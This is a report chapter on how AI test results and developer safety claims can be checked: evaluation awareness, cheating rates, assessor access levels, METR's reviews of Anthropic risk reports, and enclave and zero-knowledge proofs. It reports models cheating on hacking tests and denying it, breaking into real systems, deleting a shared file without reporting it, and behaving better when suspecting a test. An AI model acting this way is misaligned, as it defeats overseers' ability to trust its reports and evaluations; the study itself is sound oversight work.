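Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, did not attack in this experiment. Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may come from the model's greater awareness that someone could be testing its alignment, since models that suspect a test generally don't attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether awareness or better training explains the newer models' behaviour. Training may well have helped, but this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

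The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these results entirely because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the conclusions. This was the right decision, and readers should check whether developers do the same in their own reports. A developer that counted such runs as good behaviour would publish a better-looking but less reliable number.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. A model's belief about that can be wrong, as it was in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told, incorrectly, that they were in a simulation without internet access. Some models also say they are in a simulation while doing ordinary work for users.

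Testers can respond by making their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated work that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. This makes favourable results for those models more credible, though the paper still lists evaluation awareness as a limitation. Six months later, AISI had trouble with GPT-6 Astra in a different simulation, which suggests that testers will have to check whether each new model can tell the test from real use.

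### Cheating on the task

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study for the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions and examined all 1,518 records. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, they passed 41.5% of the time, but they cheated in 37.1% of those passes. Without those passes, the success rate was 26.1%. For some models, the kind of score that is published, which counts those passes too, would have been up to five times too high.

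The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions against cheating, which warned that it meant automatic failure. Eight models still had passes that involved cheating, and for four models some of the instructions made cheating more common.

A customer who wants a capable model should therefore discount a high score if the developer hasn't checked the records. Kouremetis points out that Anthropic reported near-perfect results for Claude Opus 4.6 on a well-known set of hacking challenges without such a check. Earlier reviews of other results found much less cheating, in 0.3% of records in one case and 3.4% of successful attempts in another, so the size of the correction varies widely. This objection doesn't apply to a low score on a dangerous ability, because cheating would normally have raised the score.

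Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading the records. In July, AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Cheating can also cause harm outside the test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

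On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of how often models cheat on ordinary work. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 settings, with five repeats of each variant, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, a model had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The results for 20 models, in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and the news reports about it, cover an enormous range:

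| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The low rates are better evidence than a developer's own figures would be. Gray Swan writes the scenarios, runs every model on them and promises to publish every result, so a developer can't choose its best score. Gray Swan also keeps the test items private. The high rates at the bottom of the table show that the scenarios give models opportunities to cheat.

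A model can still recognise that a private scenario is a test, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% cheating rate may be lower than its rate in real work. The figure also doesn't show that the model earned its scores on other tests without cheating, because a model that behaves well on ordinary tasks may cheat on a difficult hacking challenge. Nor does an average show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the rest would score 4%, almost the same as the two Claude models. A company choosing a model for similar work would need the result for each scenario.

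## What outside assessors are allowed to see

Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, but such tests are little help in checking a developer's claims about an unreleased model, what a model could do without its safeguards, or how staff decided to release it. Outside assessors need the developer's cooperation to check these claims, and the developer usually decides how much to show them.

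### Which false claims each kind of access can expose

| Access | What the assessor can do | A false claim it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Use the model as a customer would | "Our filters block these requests" |
| Early access to outputs (black-box) | Run private tests before release | "The model can't do this", when ordinary prompting shows that it can |
| The model's written reasoning | Read how it reached an answer | "It failed because it lacks the ability", when it chose not to answer |
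| Versions without refusal training or filters | Measure ability separately from safeguards | "The model isn't dangerous", when only a filter makes it look harmless |
| Word probabilities and further training (grey-box) | Measure rare answers and train the model on new examples | "It never gives this answer" |
| Full internals (white-box) | Inspect and alter the model's inner workings | "It has no hidden abilities" |
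| Documents and logs | Compare internal results and decisions with the published account | "We published all our results" |
| Staff interviews | Ask people separately what happened | "Staff follow our written procedure" |

A language model gives every possible next word a probability and then picks one. An assessor with grey-box access can read those probabilities. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An assessor who only collects 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), while one with grey-box access can calculate the chance of that answer directly.

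White-box access should expose the most about a model, because it allows every test the other kinds do and many more. But the evidence for its benefits comes from models that anyone can download. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

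An assessor needs documents written by the developer to find a test result that the developer left out of its report, because no amount of access to the model will reveal it. Preferably, the assessor should also be able to interview staff who can say whether the documents are right.

### Three access levels for testing a model

Charnock and colleagues combined the kinds of access into three levels, each with a matching amount of information and time. They wanted to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which tells developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means.

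| | Access Level 1 (AL1) | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Outputs, written reasoning, versions from during training, versions without refusals, filters on or off | Further training, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, the filters' responses | Full internals, custom training methods, the filters themselves |
| Information | Topics in the training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model, its statements about its own tests, how the safeguards work | Detailed test methods and settings | Full internal test reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data |
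| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large jump in ability | A release that depends on the results |

The code treats twenty business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. Britain's AISI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. With so little time, assessors mostly have to use tests they already have, and can't build new ones or rerun those that failed. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the code calls "best practice", but some assessors have received much less time than AL1 provides.

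A longer evaluation can delay a release, and if the developer keeps changing the model during it, the assessor's results may be for a version that nobody will use.

Extra access of one kind often can't make up for a lack of another. For example, an assessor who can study a model only through its outputs will find it very hard to detect a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour), even with the complete training data. An assessor who has only a few days will hardly have time to read detailed documents, let alone act on them.

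Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for the leading developers. They based the levels on public information, so some assessors may privately get more access than the group knew about.

### Four levels of assurance about a company

An assessor could have AL3 access to one model and still know little about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a separate scale for how far readers can rely on an audit of the whole company.

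| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs of several versions, written reasoning, a few documents, the company's written statements | The auditor's own tests, some attempts to make the model misbehave, interviews about who is responsible for what | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internals, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff from several teams | Rerunning some of the company's tests, checking that the audited model is the deployed one, comparing practice with policy | Early to mid-2026 |
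| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models' internals, training data, all relevant staff, authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, reviewing major decisions as the company makes them, accounting for computing power | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The whole company, including its buildings at short notice, and records that reveal tampering | Several independent teams, surprise inspections, hardware checks, rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027 |

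Brundage and colleagues made these forecasts in January 2026, and the dates for AAL-2 and above depend on investment. They estimate costs of $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the top two levels, but call these estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

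An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. The auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That conclusion can be true and useful, but it doesn't cover abilities that take more skill to elicit, or systems the company didn't mention.

AAL-2 is the lowest level at which Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to catch a company that publishes only its favourable test results. At that level the auditor reruns some of the tests and reads the records behind the release decision. It is also the lowest level at which the auditor checks whether customers are using the same model that was audited.

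### Why one model is a poor guide to a company

Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor correctly assesses the part examined but misjudges the company's overall risk. A developer has many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and versions with different safeguards for particular customers. An audit of the public flagship can't show whether the others are safe. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face in 2026 was still in testing, so even a perfect audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed it.

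The company's flagship product can also change after the audit while the underlying model stays the same. The company may connect the product to a new tool, loosen a filter or send some users' requests to another model. An audit from last month may then describe a version of the product that is no longer in use.

A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request in one conversation but help with harmless-looking pieces of it in several others. Conversely, a company may keep a worrying model under control with good safeguards.

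Security has a similar problem, because a company may protect its public service well but its stored models badly. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without any of the filters the auditor had tested.

For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole. This is harder and costs more, and they accept that a narrow audit can still be worth doing if its conclusions don't go beyond its evidence.

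### What it would take to rule out deception

Suppose a company has 50 internal systems, one of which lacks proper safeguards. An auditor who picks ten at random has a 20% chance of examining that system. But if the company draws up the list of systems and leaves that one off, the auditor won't find it even by checking the other 49. At AAL-2, auditors still have to assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

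An AAL-3 auditor can look for gaps in the list by accounting for the company's computing power. If a company owns 100,000 AI chips, it has nine million chip-days over 90 days. If its records cover 95% of those, the missing 450,000 chip-days would be enough to run 5,000 chips in secret for the whole period. The auditor wouldn't know what the company had done with them, but would know how large a hidden project could be.

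This calculation depends on an accurate count of chips and accurate logs of their use. A company determined to cheat could hide a building or tamper with the monitoring software. AAL-3 auditors assume that the monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues therefore think that a very sceptical outsider wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

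At AAL-4, auditors check those assumptions as well. They inspect buildings and hardware, use records that are hard to alter without being noticed, and have specialists try to defeat the checks. Several teams work independently, so that a company can't succeed by fooling or corrupting just one team. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this standard from arms-control treaties, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

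The summary of the AAL-4 proposal says that auditors at this level can "rule out" materially significant deception, but according to the detailed description, a completely new method of evasion could still succeed. Nobody has carried out an AAL-4 audit, so there is no record of how well it would work.

### METR's review of the Claude Opus 4.6 risk report

The testing organisation METR has published unusually detailed accounts of what a developer let it see. In February 2026 Anthropic gave METR the full text of a report on "sabotage risk", the danger that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for its model Claude Opus 4.6. It considered eight ways the risk could arise, such as the model secretly doing poor work on safety research or corrupting the training data of later models.

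According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), a small METR team read the unredacted report and a draft review by an internal Anthropic team whose job is to challenge arguments like the report's. The METR team then asked more than two dozen questions. METR sent Anthropic its own draft review on February 25, and Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3.

Anthropic planned to remove five passages from the public version. METR judged them on four questions:

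- what kind of material Anthropic had removed;
- whether its stated reasons were right;
- whether it had struck a fair balance with the public's interest;
- whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements.

Anthropic labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of these four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety", and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR accepted all five redactions, but thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

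A redaction review gives the public judgements they can't make themselves by reading the report. But it covers only what was in the report before redaction. METR did not assess whether the report should have included other information that Anthropic had shared with it privately.

METR then rated Anthropic's main claims. It rated the presentation of the evidence "sufficient" wherever it gave a rating, but was more critical of the reasoning:

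| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6's sabotage is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agree |
| Risk is also low for similar models | Significant issues | Mostly agree |
| Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own | Significant issues, then sufficient after revision | Mostly agree, then agree |
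| Anthropic's tests of the model's alignment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Its limited abilities make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Significant issues | Agree |

METR calls an issue "significant" if it makes a claim meaningfully less certain without overturning the report's main conclusion, and "critical" if it overturns that conclusion. METR found no critical issues. It agreed with Anthropic on five of the eight routes to catastrophe and mostly agreed on the other three.

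METR had two major objections. It said Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios without closely studying whether the model recognised them as tests, or how that changed its behaviour. It also said Anthropic offered little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

METR could accept the conclusion while doubting much of the argument for it because Anthropic had several lines of defence, and a weakness in one didn't invalidate the whole case. METR also had its own evidence, and Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR wrote that it would have been less confident without that record. Relying on such a record is reasonable for a model already on sale, but a reviewer deciding whether a new model should be released wouldn't have one.

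Some of the private answers helped Anthropic's case. METR dropped one objection after learning why the model had become more willing to help with safety research. Other answers had mixed effects. Anthropic disclosed faults in an experiment on how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than the company had reported. This slightly reduced METR's concern about that ability but slightly increased its concern that other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

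After Anthropic's revisions, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. It published both versions of the review and recommends the earlier one, which covers the February text it first received (METR, 2026). Publishing only the later version would have hidden how much of Anthropic's argument had needed correcting.

### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Opus 4.6 could not replace its researchers. Anthropic asked them whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. It reported that none of the 16 thought so.

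Five of the survey respondents had at first answered differently. Three thought it likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. In March METR objected that the contact might have pressured them, and that a small survey would not reliably catch new abilities.

Anthropic used the same survey in another risk report, on whether its models could automate scientific research. This time it showed METR the questions and a summary of its conversations with the five. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard.

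But METR also learned that one of the five had never directly given the new answer. Anthropic had decided that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the reply as a no. In March, METR had repeated the claim that all five had changed their answers. One miscounted reply hardly alters the result, but METR could find the mistake only after seeing more of the evidence behind the published number.

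The questions also revealed a much larger weakness, which was that the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%". Sixteen people who each saw a 45% chance would have given the same result as 16 who saw no chance. The survey's title named the danger threshold it was meant to help rule in or out, and one heading asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Based on its own trials with programmers, METR also doubted that employees can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

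METR objected to the logic as well as the survey. It argued that even if AI can't do all of the research, it might run and analyse every experiment while humans choose the direction, and that alone could dramatically speed up AI development.

METR (2026) wrote that, based on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would "likely disagree" that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research.

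### How the reviews changed

METR had first tried this kind of review in 2025, on a report about the older models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

| | 2025 pilot | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Sabotage | Sabotage | Automated research |
| Start of review to final draft | August 20 to October 28 | February 11 to March 4 | March 6 to April 27 |
| Main private evidence | Unredacted report, internal review, test samples, a checklist, one staff interview | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to questions | Internal review, survey questions, monitoring results, material from the March review |
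| METR on Anthropic's conclusion | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed |
| METR on Anthropic's evidence | Sufficient overall | Weak for several claims | Inadequate by itself |

The pilot had one check that METR's account of the March review doesn't mention. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would be misleading. METR then arranged to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had completed only one interview, which produced no substantial contradictions.

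The list also helped METR catch a mistake without using the model. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on how the model wrote out its reasoning. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

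Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, but METR had no direct way to check them. A company that wanted to mislead a reviewer could have given false estimates with little risk.

By the last version of the pilot review, significant issues had fallen from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's team said it largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern.

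METR's growing dissatisfaction doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic became less careful. In 2025 Anthropic could argue that Opus 4 often failed at tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. By 2026 Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests of independent work, so the company relied on asking staff instead.

Anthropic checked each text for confidential information before publication. These checks led to no changes in 2025 or May 2026, and METR reworded one minor point in March 2026. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of either 2026 review, a power METR wants to remove in future. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so readers would at least have noticed if it never appeared.

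### Reviewing an argument and making one

METR started its reviews from Anthropic's arguments and asked whether the evidence, most of which came from Anthropic, supported them. In an independent assessment, the assessor would decide which dangers to consider, what evidence to collect and which tests to run.

A reviewer can work much faster, and may still notice what the company left out. METR, for example, pointed out that Anthropic's report should have said its conclusion about future models depended on no other major AI developer using Claude on a large scale. But a reviewer who spends three weeks on the eight dangers a company has listed has little time to look for others.

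METR did have some results of its own, though it had not collected them for the review. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it had found 19 cases of cheating by Opus 4.6 and five by its predecessor, though it had used different software and detection methods for the two. These results gave METR a reason to question Anthropic's account of the model's character.

METR has been careful about what it calls its work. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that nobody should consider METR to have "audited" OpenAI's GPT-4 or the early Claude models, because it lacked the necessary access and had no right to disclose its findings. The 2025 and 2026 reviews are a large improvement. METR has since gone further and published an "independent assessment" of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026.

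The developer may also be the one who describes an outside assessor's findings. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that METR's testing "was consistent with" Anthropic's view that the model remained well below its human engineers. "Consistent" could mean that METR had strong evidence for this view, or only that its tests did not contradict it.

The company still controls whether most of these reviews happen. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that could, for instance, compress two years of AI progress into one, and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's leaders and governing bodies decide whether both conditions hold, although many employees see the full report and could object.

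When the rule applies, its terms are good. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive the report with only legally necessary redactions. They may publish anything except confidential information, which was not guaranteed in the pilot reviews because those were subject to a veto. But according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report and did not. Mowshowitz thinks it should request one next time.

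### Government testers

Governments have received some of the deepest access to safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, details of how their safeguards worked and which weaknesses they already knew about. The testers also got several versions of the filters and could see the scores the filters gave to requests. These scores show how close a blocked request came to getting through, which outsiders otherwise have to guess, so testers can use them to improve an attack step by step.

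This goes beyond AL1 on safeguards, but AISI had a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, much less time than under AL1. Charnock and colleagues also cite the two governments' 2024 joint test of OpenAI's o1 as a sign that longer access could lead to clearer conclusions.

Government testers can work with secret information about weapons that a company or charity may not be allowed to see. Brundage and colleagues think governments will probably have to take part in AAL-4 audits for this reason, and because governments can enforce the results. They prefer private organisations for most other audits, since governments may lack the technical staff or move too slowly.

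### Security and confidentiality

Developers have good reasons not to show outsiders everything. The probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size and design, and deeper access could help someone reconstruct parts of it. A version of the model that doesn't refuse requests could help a dishonest assessor plan a cyberattack. Even an honest assessor might leak a list of weak points in the safeguards, or carry know-how from one developer to another.

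Most of these risks depend on how the developer gives access. Assessors can run white-box tests through a controlled connection while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or they can work in the developer's offices. The developer can give them temporary accounts, record what they open and limit each person to what their task requires. Companies preparing a merger already use "clean teams", who may see a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where those secrets would give an unfair advantage.

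Assessors can take precautions too. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

Such secrecy limits how many people can notice a mistake in the evidence. During the 2025 pilot, METR at first kept Anthropic's material within a small team but was later able to share information about the report with the rest of its core staff.

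Assessors should also be able to keep their tests confidential from the developer, which could otherwise prepare its next model for them. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that protect the developer's secrets and hide the assessor's questions from the developer. AISI and Anthropic have tried a version that uses secure hardware, though only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

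Deep access also takes staff time, and the people who could set it up safely may be busy with a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms, to avoid negotiating each time, and one employee to coordinate the assessment. This would help, but someone still has to answer the assessor's questions, and answering METR's two dozen questions required people who knew the model well.

None of this removes the risk of a leak, and some material may be too dangerous to show to more than a few people. Brundage and colleagues accept that a company may refuse access for a good reason. If it gives no adequate reason, they say, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do, and the two sides should have a fair way to settle the dispute.

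## Proving a test result with hardware and cryptography

Developers keep their models' weights secret, and assessors want to keep their questions secret so that developers can't prepare for them. Readers of a test result therefore can't check the score themselves and have to trust whoever reports it. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs could let a company show that a particular test on a particular model gave a particular score, without making the weights or questions public.

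### Hashes and commitments

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one digit of a model's weights produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A company that publishes a model's hash commits itself to that exact file without showing it. If the company later gives an auditor a different file, the auditor can calculate that file's hash and see that it doesn't match the published one.

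A plain hash doesn't hide anything that is easy to guess. If a developer commits to a danger threshold by publishing the hash of "45%", a reader can hash every percentage from 0 to 100 and find the match. The developer should therefore add a long random number to the threshold before hashing, and keep that number secret until revealing the threshold.

A company could still commit to a model and a test and then invent the score. It needs a way to show that the score came from running that model on that test.

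### Running the test in an enclave

One way to prove a test result is to use an enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter what happens inside. The hardware hashes the software in the enclave and signs a statement containing that hash, called an attestation. According to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026), the recipient checks that the signature traces back to the hardware vendor, that the software's hash matches the one the recipient calculates from the published code, and that the hashes of the input and output also match.

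Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an audit procedure on this:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. An enclave starts from published software, creates a new encryption key and attests that the key is its own.
3. The developer encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only this enclave can read them.
4. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the model or the test code from interfering with the rest of the enclave, and produces one overall score.
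5. The enclave signs an attestation linking the hashes of the model and test to the score, and publishes it in a public log.
6. Another enclave later serves the model to users, but shuts down if the model's hash differs from the audited one. Each answer comes with an attestation linking it to the model and its score.

The last step would reveal if a company swapped models after the audit, which an auditor limited to queries can't rule out. But the printed pseudocode signs the hashes of the model and test, not the score. Anyone building the system would have to sign the score too, as the main text describes, or a company could attach a false score to a valid signature.

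Schnabl and colleagues tried the procedure on Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, using Amazon's Nitro enclaves. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic messages. These enclaves couldn't use a graphics processor (GPU), so the model ran on an ordinary processor, in compressed form to save memory. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

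| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The paper's headline figure, 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, is for the ordinary processor without an enclave. At the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and took 110 times as long. A test in which the model writes a million tokens would take over six days and cost $58 in the enclave, compared with 83 minutes and $1.20 on the GPU. The delay is the bigger problem, and most of it comes from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave on a GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU use.

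That hardware has since improved. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues noted that an enclave couldn't span several GPUs, which ruled out large models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up that also encrypts the links between GPUs and has a remote checker verify the processor and GPUs together.

The procedure lets a developer audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model was made from the full one. The attestation doesn't establish that the two behave alike. The full model scored 7.5 percentage points higher on the knowledge questions, although it also ran with a different context size. In a dangerous-capability test, a gap like that would make the deployed model look safer than it is.

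### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), the usual version for AI uses public test data and keeps the model secret. The company proves that the model reaches a certain accuracy or meets a fairness measure on that data.

The company first commits to the weights. It then runs the model, records the calculations and encodes the record as polynomials. A rule such as "this layer's output follows from its input" becomes an equation between polynomials, which the checker tests at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the degree is a million and the checker picks from 2¹²⁴ possible points, a false equation has less than one chance in 10³¹ of passing. Random masking keeps the checker from learning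 the weights from the values it sees. In practice, the company derives the random points from a hash of the proof so far, so it can publish one file that anyone can check later.

The first practical systems, around 2021, handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). In 2024 South and colleagues applied such proofs to model evaluations, in work that *Beyond Training* (2026) calls foundational. Another early system, ZkAudit, let auditors check for censorship or copyrighted training data in small image and recommendation models, as *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes. Large language models took longer:

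| System | Largest model | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | Up to 15 minutes for one token | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, 16 billion of them active per token | About 9 seconds per passage of 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives most of these figures, including those for FlashProve, a rival system that Anthropic released in November 2026. The Sable system takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that proving an answer with FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to read the same text.

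These overheads are too high for proving every answer a chatbot gives, but a developer needs to prove a test result only once. At Sable's published cost of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, proving a test with 200 answers of that length would cost about $13 and take five hours on one GPU. FlashProve normally proves only one token per passage, but that is enough for a multiple-choice test where the model answers with a letter. Proving 200 such answers would take about half an hour. Long tests with agents would be much harder to prove, since they can run for days and use tools that these proofs don't cover.

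Proof systems like these also require exact arithmetic, but AI models normally use rounded decimals, and the rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds them. Sable and FlashProve therefore prove a version of the model rewritten in whole numbers. Sable's version of one model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Its versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on knowledge and mathematics tests. That may be good enough, but a developer that proves the whole-number version and sells the original still has to measure the difference between them.

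A zero-knowledge proof can hide the model from the auditor, but the company has to run the test questions to produce the proof, so it sees the test. An enclave can keep each side's files hidden from the other. For a secret biological-weapons test, that protection may be a good reason to prefer an enclave even if proofs come to take little computation.

### Checking only a sample

Checking random pieces of a calculation takes much less computation than proving all of it. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), Jin, Zhang and colleagues describe a scheme in which a provider runs its model on ordinary hardware at nearly full speed and gives the client hashes of the intermediate results. The client later picks pieces at random, and an enclave recomputes them. The pieces can be small enough to fit in an enclave that couldn't hold the whole model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic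 Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that its own spot check took about 12 milliseconds to verify, compared with 2.4 seconds for a zkLLM proof that took 388 seconds to generate.

Spot checks are good at catching a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, because nearly every piece will then be wrong. They are worse at catching a false test score. With Song's default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song chose the settings to catch common ways of saving money, which affect large parts of the calculation. But a developer who wants a lower score on a dangerous test only has to change the final letter of some answers, which may be one token among hundreds. Lowering the tolerance to a tenth would make proving take 6.6 times as much work and still allow this change.

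### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose a developer has set 45% as its threshold for concern. It publishes an attestation, with all signatures valid, that the model with hash A answered 76 of 200 questions (38%) correctly on the test with hash B.

| Question | What the attestation establishes |
|---|---|
| Which model took the test? | The file with hash A |
| Which test was it? | The code, questions and settings with hash B |
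| What was the score? | 76 out of 200 |
| Was it a good test, with a sensible threshold? | Nothing |
| Did the developer withhold other runs? | Nothing |
| Do customers get the same system? | Nothing, unless the developer also attests its answers to them |
| Can the hardware be trusted? | Nothing, since the attestation depends on it |

An enclave can sign the result of a useless test. It would have signed the result of the hiring audit described in an earlier section, whose scores came from a random number generator. If an employer supplied real records, an enclave could prove that the impact ratios were calculated correctly from the file, but not that the file included every applicant. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out a similar limit for web data in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. Secure hardware can establish which site the data came from, but not whether the site is right.

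Jin, Duan and colleagues found the same limit when they used an enclave to prove that a chatbot's safety filter had run. They altered the filter's code, the attestation or the answer 210 times, and the checks caught every change. The enclave slowed responses by about a third. But the filter recognised only 54% of unsafe messages, and a dishonest developer could study its public code for ways to get round it. The researchers warn against advertising proof that a filter ran as proof of safety.

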